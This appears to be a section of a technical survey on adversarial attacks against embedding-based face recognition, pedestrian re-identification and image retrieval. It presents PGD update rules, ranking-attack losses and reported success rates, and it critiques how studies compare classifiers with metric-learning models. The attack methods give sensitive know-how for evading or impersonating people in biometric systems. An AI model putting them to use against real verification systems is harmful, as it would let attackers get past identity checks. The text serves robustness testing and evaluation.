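*Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* argues that one fixed threshold is a poor rule because the meaning of "unknown" changes as more people enrol. Günther, Cruz and Rudd (2017), in *Toward Open-Set Face Recognition*, found that probabilities from an extreme value machine, a statistical model designed to reject unknown inputs, worked better than thresholds on similarity scores. *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (2026) uses agreement on the top-ranked identity instead. A constant score of −T² does not describe either of the last two rules. To attack the extreme value machine, DeepFool would need the machine's probabilities as scores. Ranks change in jumps and have no useful gradient, so attacking the consensus rule would need a smooth approximation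 or a search that, like Dong and colleagues', uses only the final decision.

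## Attacks that change the embedding distance as much as possible

The restated DeepFool needs the system's threshold or gallery because these define the boundary where it stops. The more common attack on embeddings needs only a reference. Within a set limit on pixel change, it moves the probe's embedding as far as possible from the true reference (evasion) or as close as possible to someone else's (impersonation).

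### The update rule

Let D(x) be the distance between the embedding of an image x and the reference. For evasion, projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇D(x_t)) )

- x_t is the image after t steps.
- ∇D(x_t) is the gradient, with one number per pixel value. It gives the rate at which the distance changes with that value.
- The sign function reduces each of these numbers to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the same amount.
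- α is the size of one step.
- Π is the projection. It resets any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the limit, and keeps all values in the valid range.

For impersonation, D is the distance to the target's reference and the plus becomes a minus.

The sign function suits an L-infinity limit because, if D were linear, the best change within the limit would move every value by the full ε in the direction of its gradient. The distance would then grow by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. The L-infinity version of DeepFool divides the margin by the same sum to estimate the ε it needs. In the linear case, the same equation therefore gives both the distance PGD gains with a fixed ε and the ε DeepFool needs to cover a fixed distance. Real distances are not linear, so taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time usually works better than taking a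 single step of size ε, as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does.

The attack's rule doesn't use a label or a threshold. The distance keeps rising smoothly as the embedding crosses a boundary, so the gradient still gives a direction and the attack continues until it runs out of steps. Suppose the embeddings lie on the unit circle, with the reference at 0° and the probe at 20°, and the pixel limit lets the attack rotate the probe's embedding by 70°. The embedding crosses the class boundary at 30° and the edge of the acceptance region at 60°, and ends at 90°, where its distance from the reference is 1.41. DeepFool, adapted to the same threshold, ends at 60.8°.

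A distance attack loses this advantage if it stops as soon as the label changes, as Massoli and colleagues' untargeted attack on embeddings does. Distance attacks also need a second photograph or a random start to avoid a zero gradient at the first step.

### Success at a given size and size needed for success

A fixed-budget attack measures the share of probes that fail at a chosen ε, while a minimal-perturbation attack measures how large a change each probe needs to fail. Suppose five probes need changes of 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.5 and 3 grey levels. A perfect minimal attack returns these five numbers, from which the tester can read the median, 0.9, and the success rate at any limit, such as 60% at one grey level and 80% at two. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which introduced FMN, gives this as the reason to prefer minimal attacks. PGD with a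 limit of one grey level gives only the 60% figure and must be rerun for every other limit.

For embeddings, however, PGD has the advantage of not using the threshold, so the tester can compare the final distances from one run, at a fixed perturbation size, with any threshold. A minimal attack has to be rerun for each threshold, though each run covers every perturbation size. PGD is also simpler because it only needs clipping to enforce its size limit. A minimal attack requires the answer to change, and as Cinà and colleagues note, this condition is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot solve the minimal problem directly.

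Testing at a single perturbation limit can give the wrong ranking of two models. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) compares its own training method, ARAFT, with plain adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. Both aim to make place recognition models more robust. These models find where a photograph was taken by retrieving similar photographs with known locations. With a limit of 1/255, ARAFT gave more correct first results on all four test sets. At 2/255 the two methods were nearly level on one of the models, with averages of 46.1% and 46.4%, and at 4/255 plain adversarial training led by 32.0% to 22.8%.

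Success rates also provide little information near 0% or 100%. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) ran a face evasion attack at six limits and scored the same altered images using two ways of preparing a photograph for the network. The table shows three of the limits, with the success rate under the first preparation and how much the second reduced the attack's effect.

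| Limit | Success rate | Drop in success rate | Rise in cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 3.2% | 2.7 points | 0.030 |
| 16/255 | 59.6% | 22.2 points | 0.037 |
| 32/255 | 96.3% | 5.2 points | 0.028 |

The preparation changed the similarity by about the same amount each time, but the success rate differed greatly only in the middle row. The average distance before and after an attack is therefore worth reporting alongside the success rate.

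### Pedestrians and faces

The clearest comparison between attacking classes and attacking distances comes from person re-identification, the task of finding the same pedestrian in images from different cameras. Bai, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Metric Attack and Defense for Person Re-identification*, trained three networks with a classification loss and one with the triplet loss. In the Market-1501 test set, they altered each person's gallery images by at most 5 grey levels per pixel value to increase their distance from that person's probe images. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when all the correct images rank near the top.

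| Network | Training loss | Clean | One step | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | classification | 77.5% | 7.1% | 0.4% |
| ResNeXt-50 | classification | 78.2% | 10.5% | 0.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | classification | 79.1% | 9.2% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50 | triplet | 67.9% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

Aiming the same iterative method at the class loss of the first network reduced mAP only to 52.9%. The method and the network were the same, so the difference comes from the choice of target. Triplet training doesn't seem to explain DeepFool's failure, since the triplet-trained network (last row) was no harder to attack than the others, and its mAP fell almost to zero.

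The attack should also use the same distance as the system. Bai and colleagues tried a learned distance that weights the embedding's dimensions differently. Attacks did less damage when they targeted the Euclidean distance but the system ranked images by the learned distance, or vice versa.

FGSM and PGD normally increase a classification loss. For face recognition, *AdvBiom* (Deb, Mistry and Parthe, 2023) replaces that loss with one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings. In its example with ArcFace, two images match if their similarity is above 0.36, a threshold that accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. One FGSM step reduced the similarity between a photograph and its altered copy to 0.27, and PGD reduced it to 0.12. The threshold corresponds to an angle of 69° between embeddings, compared with 74° for FGSM and 83° for PGD, so PGD went well past the boundary. Deb and colleagues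 note that PGD's change was also more visible. The example compares a single photograph with its own altered copy, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often it works.

Mahmoudifar's master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack* (June 2026), is a larger and more recent test. It used the PyTorch port of Sandberg's FaceNet, with weights trained on the VGGFace2 photo collection. The system accepted pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.227, the equal error rate threshold on separate validation identities. Mahmoudifar attacked 200 pairs of the same person and 200 pairs of different people, all of which the system had classified correctly, and altered only the first image in each pair. The thesis's limits on pixel changes apply to values between −1 and 1, so the largest limit, 0.010, is only about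 1.3 grey levels.

| Limit in grey levels | Evasion, FGSM | Evasion, PGD | Impersonation, FGSM | Impersonation, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 6.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| 0.51 | 14.5% | 16.5% | 29.0% | 32.5% |
| 0.77 | 22.5% | 27.5% | 43.5% | 55.5% |
| 1.02 | 31.5% | 39.0% | 62.5% | 72.0% |
| 1.28 | 39.5% | 49.5% | 72.0% | 82.5% |

These rates may understate what PGD can do. It took seven steps of ε/7, so a pixel value reached the limit only if its gradient kept the same sign at every step. Kira and colleagues set the step size α to 2ε divided by the number of steps, which lets a pixel value change direction and still reach the limit.

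However, the attack may be harder to carry out in practice. Mahmoudifar altered face crops that the system had already detected and aligned. Saving such a crop as an ordinary image would erase changes of a quarter of a grey level. Compressing the altered crops as JPEG files at quality 50 reduced PGD's overall success at the largest limit from 66% to 40%, although the attack was not designed to withstand compression. Resampling can also reduce an attack's success. Parlayıcı and colleagues altered images on the assumption that they would only be resized. When the images went through face detection and alignment instead, the success rate of a standard attack fell from 54.8% to 24.4%.

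### Is evasion or impersonation easier?

In the Turku results, impersonation was easier than evasion at every limit, as it was for most of the models that Yang and colleagues tested. The distance to the threshold is again a likely reason. The mean similarity was 0.607 for genuine pairs and −0.009 for pairs of different people. With a threshold of 0.227, evasion had to lower the similarity of an average genuine pair by 0.38, while impersonation had to raise the similarity of an average pair of different people by only 0.24.

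A competition at the 2025 International Joint Conference on Biometrics had the opposite result. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers used an ArcFace model to alter one image in each pair, then tested the altered images on face models that participants had built to resist attacks. The attacker had no access to those models. The table shows success rates for the two gradient attacks in the final test: PI-FGSM, which concentrates its changes in patches, and SI-FGSM, which combines gradients from rescaled copies of the image.

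| Entry | Equal error rate, clean images | PI-FGSM, evasion | PI-FGSM, impersonation | SI-FGSM, evasion | SI-FGSM, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team-Roma | 4.1% | 40.6% | 19.8% | 14.0% | 6.1% |
| Gradient Ascent-0 | 12.9% | 27.6% | 13.9% | 20.8% | 10.9% |
| Gradient Ascent-1 | 13.1% | 30.5% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 11.2% |
| SaeidUCC | 39.2% | 41.2% | 46.8% | 41.3% | 47.1% |

Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion is generally easier, which holds for the first three entries. The fourth made so many errors on clean images that its figures are weak evidence about attacks. The same problem affects some of the others. Both Gradient Ascent entries had lower "success" rates for SI-FGSM impersonation than error rates on clean images, so that attack may have achieved nothing against them.

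The difference from the Turku thesis probably comes from the attacker's access to the model. An evasion attack can move the embedding out of the acceptance region in almost any direction, so a perturbation made on one network has a good chance of working on another. Impersonation requires a particular direction, which may be different on another network. With white-box access, the attacker can compute that direction exactly, so the distance to the threshold matters more. People testing their own model have this access, so impersonation isn't necessarily the harder goal for them.

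The organisers included DeepFool among the ten attacks they gave participants for training, but left it out of the final test, where they used attacks that transfer well or imitate image damage. DeepFool's perturbations barely cross one model's boundary, so they are unlikely to cross another model's.

### Changing a ranking

An attack on a retrieval system succeeds if it changes the order of the results. *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense* (Zhou, Niu and colleagues, ECCV 2020) expresses this goal as a set of distance inequalities. A candidate c ranks above another item x for the query q if d(q, c) < d(q, x). To rank first, c must satisfy this inequality for every other item.

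Because the rank itself has no useful gradient, Zhou and colleagues add up the amounts by which the inequalities fail:

L_raise = Σ_x max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x))

L_lower = Σ_x max(0, d(q, x) − d(q, c))

Each term is a triplet loss without a margin. PGD alters the candidate's image to reduce L_raise if the candidate should move up the ranking, or L_lower if it should move down. Suppose the candidate is 0.9 from the query and three other items are at 0.4, 0.7 and 1.2. The candidate ranks third, and L_raise is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.7. If the attack brings the candidate to 0.6, it ranks second and the loss is 0.2. Once the candidate is closer than 0.4, it ranks first and the loss is zero, so the attack does stop at a boundary, but one that determines the ranking.

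An attacker can also alter the query. This changes the query's distance to every item, so unrelated products might appear in the results. To avoid this, Zhou and colleagues add a term that keeps the other top results in place.

The experiments covered both kinds of attack on triplet-trained networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and eBay product photographs (Stanford Online Products). The table gives the chosen item's average position as a percentage of the list, where 0% is the top, with pixel changes limited to about 2.6 grey levels.

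| Dataset | Raise, altered candidate | Lower, altered candidate | Raise, altered query | Lower, altered query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50% → 44.6% | 2.1% → 3.4% | 50% → 45.2% | 0.5% → 0.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 50% → 36.6% | 1.9% → 5.6% | 50% → 39.4% | 0.5% → 2.1% |
| Online Products | 50% → 0.0% | 1.9% → 99.7% | 50% → 4.8% | 0.5% → 54.9% |

On product photographs, a barely visible change could send an item to either end of the list. The digit network looks robust in this table, but a perturbation limit 30 times larger raised candidates to a rank of 2.1% and lowered them to 93.9%. Altering the query still seemed to have little effect, lowering items only to 8.6%, because the extra term protects the other results. Without that term, the same attack lowered items to 94.1%.

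For place recognition, Kira and colleagues only need to remove the correct photographs from first place. They increase

s = 0.1 + (distance to the nearest correct photograph) − (distance to the nearest wrong one)

The query fails once s exceeds 0.1. Kira and colleagues warn against using max(0, s), which is common in training. If the correct photograph is at distance 0.5 and the nearest wrong one at 0.9, s is −0.3, so max(0, s) and its gradient are both zero and the attack never starts. Zhou and colleagues' losses also take a maximum with zero, but these become flat only after the attack has succeeded. Kira and colleagues use s only to guide the attack, then check the ranking against the full database.

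A tester without access to the stored items can still move the query's embedding as far as possible from its original position. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) uses this attack to test whether a search still finds similar images.

### Older results and newer models

Newer and larger embedding models remain vulnerable. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) tested whether image embeddings could still distinguish altered copies of an image from different images under attack. It reports the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a matching pair looks more similar than a non-matching one. For SSCD, a model for detecting copied images, a PGD attack with a limit of 4/255 reduced this from 0.986 to 0.057. Guessing would give 0.5, so under attack the non-matching pair nearly always looked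 more similar than the matching one.

DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta, resisted the same attack noticeably better. However, the two place-recognition models that Kira and colleagues attacked in 2026 lacked that resistance, although both build on DINOv2. Without an attack, these models ranked a correct photograph first for 84.2% and 87.9% of queries on average. Under an attack with a limit of 1/255, the share fell to 0.2% or less on every test set. This result fits a 2020 prediction by Zhou and colleagues that models for realistic tasks would be easier to attack than those for simple datasets.

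In 2019, Bai and colleagues' perturbations worked much less well on networks other than those they were made for. Even when they attacked three networks at once, a network outside those three kept an mAP of at least 14.6% on Market-1501 and 10.9% on DukeMTMC-reID. *Prompt-driven Transferable Adversarial Attack on Person Re-Identification with Attribute-aware Textual Inversion* (2025) reports an average mAP of 5.7% for models that its attack had not used, a drop of 89.9%. The perturbation limits may differ, but a low success rate with adversarial images made for other networks is now weaker evidence of robustness than it was in 2019.

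## Comparing classifiers and embedding models fairly

A failed DeepFool test can look like evidence that metric learning makes a model harder to attack. Studies that compare embedding models with classifiers disagree about this, partly because some change the training loss while others change the decision rule. These can vary independently, since many embedding models are trained as classifiers. Direct comparisons are also scarce. Ke notes that researchers have mostly studied adversarial examples in classifiers and left metric learning largely unexplored.

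### The Witwatersrand report

Mchechesi (2023) makes the clearest claim in favour of metric learning. This master's research report from the University of the Witwatersrand, *Metric Learning Versus Classification for Facial Recognition Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack*, concludes that metric learning models are generally less vulnerable than classifiers.

Mchechesi trained four architectures (SENet, ResNet-50, MobileNet and VGG16) on CASIA-WebFace, which has about 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people, and tested them on LFW. Each architecture had four versions, one for each loss. The cross-entropy and ArcFace versions classified images with their class layer, while the triplet and contrastive versions used a vote among the nearest labelled embeddings. Contrastive loss resembles triplet loss but works on pairs, pulling the embeddings of two images of one person together and pushing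 those of different people apart.

The six attacks, which did not include DeepFool, were FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, randomised versions of FGSM and PGD, and Carlini-Wagner with its confidence parameter κ set to zero. Mchechesi made adversarial versions of 50 images and reported each model's average confidence in its answer and a single right-or-wrong verdict for the whole set. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the FGSM limits in grey levels.

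| Loss | Clean accuracy | FGSM, 1.8 | FGSM, 19 | FGSM, 190 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 91.02% | 36.0%, wrong | 13.2%, wrong | 26.4%, right | 57.1%, wrong |
| ArcFace | 93.05% | 35.9%, wrong | 13.2%, wrong | 26.5%, right | 57.5%, wrong |
| Triplet | 99.96% | 33.9%, wrong | 20.1%, right | 30.6%, right | 57.4%, wrong |
| Contrastive | 99.72% | 34.1%, wrong | 19.2%, right | 29.3%, right | 57.5%, wrong |

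The best evidence for the conclusion is the FGSM column for 19 grey levels, where both classifiers fail and both metric learning models succeed. Mchechesi reports the same split in all four architectures, and again with PGD and randomised PGD at 8 grey levels. Few other studies change the loss while keeping the architecture and training data constant.

However, the report never states which network or loss produced the attack images. It describes a single set of 50 images, and its later tests of defences used only images that had fooled every model. This suggests that all 16 models received the same images. If so, at most one model was tested on images made for it. The attack formulas in the report mostly use a classification loss. If a classifier produced the images, the metric learning models were tested only on transferred attacks on class scores. Their success would then fit the weak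 effect that such attacks have on face verification and would not be evidence of robustness.

The effect of the perturbation limit is also suspicious. A limit of 190 grey levels allows every change that a limit of 1.8 allows, so raising the limit cannot weaken the best possible attack. A single FGSM step can overshoot, but the 40-step PGD attack also weakened, fooling every model at 4 grey levels and none at 77. Mchechesi takes this to mean that models recognise heavily disturbed images as adversarial more easily. A fault in the attack or the scoring is more likely, since 190 grey levels is three quarters of a pixel's full range. The seven undefended face models in *StyleAT* (2026) lost accuracy as the budget grew, as expected, although those attacks were semantic, altering the face's appearance instead of adding pixel noise.

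Confidence is a poor measure of robustness. Suppose a classifier gives three classes the scores 2, 1 and 0. Its softmax confidence in the first class is 67%. Doubling every score raises the confidence to 87%, but the classifier still gives the same answer for every image, so it is exactly as easy to fool. A nearest-neighbour vote has no softmax, and its confidence is usually the share of neighbours that agree. A gap of two percentage points between these two kinds of confidence therefore has no clear meaning.

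The Carlini-Wagner results show no advantage for metric learning. The attack fooled all 16 models, and the average confidence in the wrong answer across the four architectures was 58.1% for cross-entropy and 58.4% for triplet loss. Both averages are higher than expected, because with κ at zero the ideal adversarial image lies on the boundary, where two classes tie and neither can have a softmax probability above 50%. Either the attack went well past the boundary or the images were made for other models.

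ResNet-50 with triplet loss was also almost seven percentage points more accurate on clean images than ResNet-50 with ArcFace, and the report doesn't explain how a classifier whose outputs stand for people in CASIA-WebFace can identify people in LFW. The report also appears to contain at least one copying error. In the tests of feature squeezing, a defence that smooths images and reduces their colour depth, all 16 figures for FGSM are identical to those for undefended models under the basic iterative method. The report's hypothesis is reasonable and its choice of models is useful, but its measurements can't settle the question.

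### One network with two decision rules

Rozsa and colleagues changed only the decision rule and reached the opposite conclusion. They attacked VGG-Face with its class layer in place, then attacked systems that compared embeddings from the same network with stored templates. The architecture, weights and 2,622 people were the same throughout.

LOTS was tried against the class layer in two ways. The first steered the class probabilities towards the chosen person, as a conventional attack does. The second steered the embedding towards that person's template, as in the attacks on the distance-based systems, but stopped when the class layer identified the image as that person.

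A perceptual similarity score measures how visible the changes were. It corrects small shifts and rotations, then compares the structure of the two images, and it equals 1 if they are identical. The table shows averages for the six attackers who were not in the network's training data.

| Decision rule | What the attack steers | Success | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class layer | class probabilities | 98.4% | 0.983 |
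| Class layer | embedding | 98.3% | 0.987 |
| Euclidean threshold | embedding | 100% | 0.990 |
| Cosine threshold | embedding | 100% | 0.992 |

The second and third rows are the most informative pair. Both attacks push the embedding towards the same template, so they differ mainly in their stopping rule. The distance-based system was fooled by a less visible change, so embeddings offered no protection here. Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems using deep features are easier to attack than the end-to-end network.

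The size of the gap depends on the threshold, though. At a threshold that allows one false accept per 1,000 comparisons, an unaltered photograph would match an average of 2.6 of the 2,621 templates that belong to other people. The class layer selects only one person, so the attacker has to raise the target's score above all the others. It is easier to get within a fairly loose threshold of the target's template, and a stricter threshold would require a larger change.

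The difference in success is also narrower than it looks. Each attacker failed to reach 41 to 45 people through the class layer, and they were nearly the same people each time. Rozsa and colleagues suspect that the network has trouble recognising these people even in ordinary photographs. Their statistical tests found highly significant differences in similarity, but the thousands of attacks all started from 12 photographs.

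LOTS therefore provides good evidence about the effect of replacing a class layer with a distance threshold, but none about the effect of triplet training, because its network learned its features as a classifier.

### Closed-set and open-set systems

In *FaceSec* (2021), Tong, Chen and colleagues compared closed-set identification with open-set verification on five face networks (VGGFace, FaceNet and three sizes of ArcFace) and found the open-set systems more vulnerable. For the closed-set systems, they added a layer with 100 outputs to each network and trained it further on 150 photographs of each of 100 people. The open-set systems used the original networks and a cosine threshold that accepted one in 1,000 pairs of different people.

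Each attack matched the decision rule of the system it targeted. Attacks on closed-set systems increased the classification loss, and attacks on open-set systems increased the distance to another photograph of the same person. Matching the attack to the decision rule avoids the main weakness of the Witwatersrand report.

The conclusion comes from attacks in which the attacker knows neither the target's architecture nor its training data. Tong and colleagues made the images on substitute networks and transferred them to VGGFace and FaceNet. Simulated glasses, stickers and face masks evaded the closed-set systems in 1% to 30% of cases and the open-set systems in 13% to 79%. PGD, the only attack that spread small changes over the whole image, succeeded more often against the closed-set systems. With changes limited to 8 grey levels, its success rate was 40% against closed-set VGGFace and 26%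 against open-set VGGFace, and the corresponding rates for FaceNet were 83% and 55%. The published transfer results for small digital perturbations therefore contradict the conclusion that open-set systems are more vulnerable.

With full access, PGD succeeded in 94% to 100% of closed-set cases and in every open-set case. These rates are too close to the maximum to rank the systems. Universal perturbations provide better support for the conclusion. A single PGD pattern shared by 20 photographs worked on 3% to 21% of them in closed-set systems. In open-set systems, it worked on 41% to 53% for four of the five networks, but only 2% for FaceNet.

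The two tasks differ in too many ways to attribute these results to the decision rule. The closed-set networks received extra training and were tested on photographs from another collection. An attack on the closed-set task succeeded if the network chose any of 99 wrong classes, while an attack on the other task had to cross a strict threshold. Tong and colleagues also defined success as one minus accuracy, which includes any errors the system made before the attack.

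The training-loss labels in *FaceSec* are also doubtful. *FaceSec* lists VGGFace and FaceNet as triplet-trained, but its FaceNet is the PyTorch port of Sandberg's softmax-trained weights, and the public VGG-Face network is a classifier. Results from these two systems are therefore not good evidence about the triplet loss.

### Training loss and architecture

A comparison can isolate the effect of the training loss only if every model uses the same decision rule. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020, first published as *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness on Face Recognition*) compares 15 face models that all accept or reject a pair of images by distance. Five of the models share the IResNet50 architecture but differ in their loss, and another group shares the CosFace loss but differs in architecture.

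The table gives the range of median perturbations that their version of Carlini-Wagner needed, as a typical change per pixel value in grey levels.

| What differs | Number of models | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss, on IResNet50 | 5 | 0.70–0.85 | 0.49–0.71 |
| Architecture, with the CosFace loss | 7 | 0.59–0.85 | 0.39–0.55 |

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, architecture affected robustness more than loss did for evasion, but not for impersonation. For evasion, the most robust architecture needed a change 44% larger than the least robust one, compared with 21% for the losses. For impersonation, the differences were about equal, at 41% for architectures and 45% for losses. Results were similar for the basic iterative method with an L-infinity limit, where architecture had the larger effect on evasion and loss had the larger effect on impersonation. Their conclusion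 that architecture matters more than loss is therefore too broad, although larger networks did tend to resist attacks better than the lightweight ones.

No loss was best against both evasion and impersonation. The CosFace version of IResNet50 was the hardest to evade, at 0.85, while ordinary softmax was the hardest to fool by impersonation, at 0.71. Part of these differences may come from the thresholds, which do not give the models the same false accept rate.

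All five losses in the controlled group train a network through class outputs, and the FaceNet model outside that group was probably trained with softmax too. *RobFR* shows how much the choice among classification losses can matter, but it doesn't cleanly compare classification with triplet training.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent work confirms that which model looks robust can depend on which model the attack images were made on. In *Attention-aggregated Attack for Boosting the Transferability of Facial Adversarial Examples*, Li and Shao (2025) attacked FaceNet, SphereFace, CosFace and ArcFace through their embeddings. They used an iterative method with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. Images made on a model always fooled that model, for both evasion and impersonation.

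Images made on SphereFace gave a different ranking:

| Target model | Evasion | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|
| SphereFace itself | 100% | 100% |
| CosFace | 95.6% | 81.0% |
| ArcFace | 62.4% | 47.5% |
| FaceNet | 63.2% | 27.9% |

The attacks with full access show no difference in robustness between FaceNet and CosFace, but a tester with only these images might conclude that FaceNet is far more robust. SphereFace and CosFace have the same architecture in *RobFR*, which probably explains why images transfer so well from one to the other. If the Witwatersrand images came from one classifier, a similar effect could have produced the apparent advantage of metric learning.

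In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) trained ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, once with an ordinary class layer and once with a layer that picks the nearest class centre by Euclidean distance. The distance layer again did better under APGD, a strong attack with a fixed perturbation budget. At a very small perturbation, accuracy collapsed with the ordinary layer but stayed high with the distance layer.

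Wang's explanation is that distances are less sensitive to changes in the embedding. Let z be the embedding, w the vector for a class and ε a change to z. The paper compares how much ε changes each score relative to its starting value:

- Ordinary score: |ε·w| / |z·w|
- Distance: at most ‖ε‖ / ‖z − w‖

If z and w have length one and are 80° apart, their ordinary score is 0.174 and the distance between them is 1.286. Moving z by 0.1 in the direction of w changes the score by 58% but the distance by at most 8%. Wang shows that in high dimensions, where most pairs of vectors are nearly at right angles, the ordinary score is almost always more sensitive than the distance.

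A classifier's decision depends on the difference between the scores of two classes, not on the relative change in a score. Adding 1 to every class score leaves all decisions the same but reduces the relative change in the example from 58% to 9%.

A more basic objection is that a distance layer of this kind, like a nearest-reference gallery, is equivalent to a linear layer with offsets. The two versions give the same answer for every image, so the smallest successful perturbation must also be the same. The difference Wang measured has to come from what the networks learned or from how well the attack handled each set of scores. Converting the trained distance layer into its linear counterpart and attacking it again can separate these explanations. If the success rate rises, the attack handled the distance scores poorly.

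Wang recognises this kind of problem in a more elaborate defence that the paper proposes. The step that updates its class centres can hide useful gradients, so Wang attacks the defence through several substitute models. The simple distance layer should get a similar check. Wang also finds that this layer separates classes less well on clean images, a drawback that remains even if the robustness is real.

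### Conditions for a fair comparison

A test of metric learning should change only the training loss. The tester can train one architecture twice on the same photographs, once with a classification loss and once with triplets, then compare the two networks using distance to the same references as the decision rule for both. A test of the decision rule should keep one set of weights and switch between a class layer and distances, as Rozsa and colleagues did. A triplet-trained network has no class layer, so the tester can train one on the enrolled people while keeping the embedding network fixed. Combining both tests gives four systems, one for each pairing of loss and decision rule, and shows whether the effect of the loss depends on the rule.

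Each system needs attack images generated using its own weights and decision rule. The search algorithm, number of steps and number of random starts should be the same across systems, since a more thorough search can make any system look weaker.

Verification systems should also have the same false accept rate, measured on the same pairs of people. Equal thresholds are not enough, because two networks can spread their embeddings differently. A stricter threshold makes evasion easier and impersonation harder, so changing the threshold alone can make the same network look weaker against one attack and stronger against the other.

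A class layer that always outputs a known identity accepts every stranger, so its false accept rate isn't comparable to an embedding model's. The tester can require a minimum score for acceptance, set to give the same false accept rate as the embedding model's distance threshold. A simpler option is to remove rejection from both systems and compare the class layer with a nearest-reference lookup over the same people.

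Perturbation sizes must also be comparable between the two systems. Changing every value by one grey level gives an L2 norm of 194 grey levels for a 112 × 112 colour image and 388 for a 224 × 224 one, although the change looks much the same. Yang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the norm by the square root of the number of values. Perturbing the same original image for both networks, and including each network's resizing in the attack, is even better. Reporting the smallest successful perturbations, or success rates at several perturbation limits, is more useful than reporting a single success rate.

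Many studies use too few images to compare models precisely. With 50 images per model and success rates near 50%, the difference between two models' success rates is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. With 100 images, as in *FaceSec*, the uncertainty is about 14 points, and with 1,000 it is about 4. Using the same photographs for both models usually narrows these ranges. Setting the threshold takes even more data, and Rozsa and colleagues used 341 million pairs. At a false accept rate of one in 1,000, 10,000 pairs produce only about ten false accepts, so chance can easily move the threshold.

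No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to meet all these conditions. The closest is the 2019 pedestrian experiment by Bai and colleagues, in which a classification-trained and a triplet-trained ResNet-50 both failed almost completely under attack. The experiment tested retrieval, which needs no threshold, so there were no false accept rates to match. A smaller perturbation limit might have separated the two networks, but the results showed no sign that triplet training offers protection. If DeepFool fails against a triplet-trained model, testers should therefore suspect a problem with the attack before concluding that the triplet loss made the model robust.

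## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

An attack can fail because no small change fools the system, or because the search missed a small change that would. The success rate looks the same either way. The checks below help to separate the two cases. They are ordered from least to most effort, because a failure at one makes the later ones pointless. They apply once the tester has fixed any set-up mistakes and aimed the attack at the system's real decision rule.

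### A case with a known answer

The best first test is a problem small enough to solve by hand. In this example, the "network" is f(x) = (2x₁, x₂), the reference is at (0, 0), the threshold is 1.0 and the probe is at (0.2, 0). The probe's embedding is (0.4, 0), so it has to move 0.6 further from the reference to reach the threshold. A change in x₁ moves the embedding twice as far, so the smallest evasion is a change of 0.3. The restated DeepFool should return 0.306, which includes the usual overshoot of 0.02. Any other answer means the code has a bug.

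The tester can also create an easy case with the real network. Suppose a probe is 0.347 from its reference and the system's threshold is 1.0. The tester lowers the threshold to 0.357 for this one test, so the attack only has to add 0.01 to the distance, and almost any usable gradient is enough for that. If the attack still fails, either its gradient is unusable or its steps are far too large. If it succeeds, the tester can raise the threshold towards 1.0 to find where the attack stops working.

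*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more general test. The tester builds a second model, as similar as possible to the first, that is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. If the attack finds no adversarial example in the second model, its failure on the original is no evidence of robustness. Passing the test doesn't prove that the attack would find any adversarial examples in the original, since those may be harder to find than the planted one.

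### Embedding distance against perturbation size

The next step is to run a distance attack such as PGD at a series of perturbation limits, for example 0.5, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, and plot the distance between the altered probe and its reference against the limit. The plot should also show the threshold and the effect of random noise of the same size.

| Shape of the curve | Likely meaning |
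|---|---|
| Rises and crosses the threshold | The attack works, and the crossing point is a perturbation size that suffices |
| Rises steadily but stays below the threshold at every limit of interest | The model may be robust, though a better attack might climb faster |
| Stays at the clean distance | The gradient is zero, or the altered image never reaches the network |
| Rises no faster than with random noise | The gradient points in a useless direction |
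| Falls as the limit grows | The search is faulty, because a larger limit allows every smaller change |

Random noise is only a baseline, and withstanding it is weak evidence of robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calculates that a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a system that fails once in a billion trials.

A flat curve often comes from gradient masking, where something in the model spoils the gradients an attack needs. Carlini and colleagues stress that masking can stop gradient attacks without removing any adversarial images. An attacker can still find them with a different loss function or by querying the system.

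Masking can happen without any deliberate defence. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) examines a classifier whose loss on some images is practically zero, which leaves almost no gradient for an attack to follow. The paper lists a gradient of 2.07 for images on which the attack succeeded and 0.03 for those on which it failed. FGSM images made using a second network, trained with the same architecture, reduced the first network's accuracy to 13.2%, while FGSM with full access to the first network reduced it to only 14.0%. The gap is small, but full access should have given the attacker a clear advantage.

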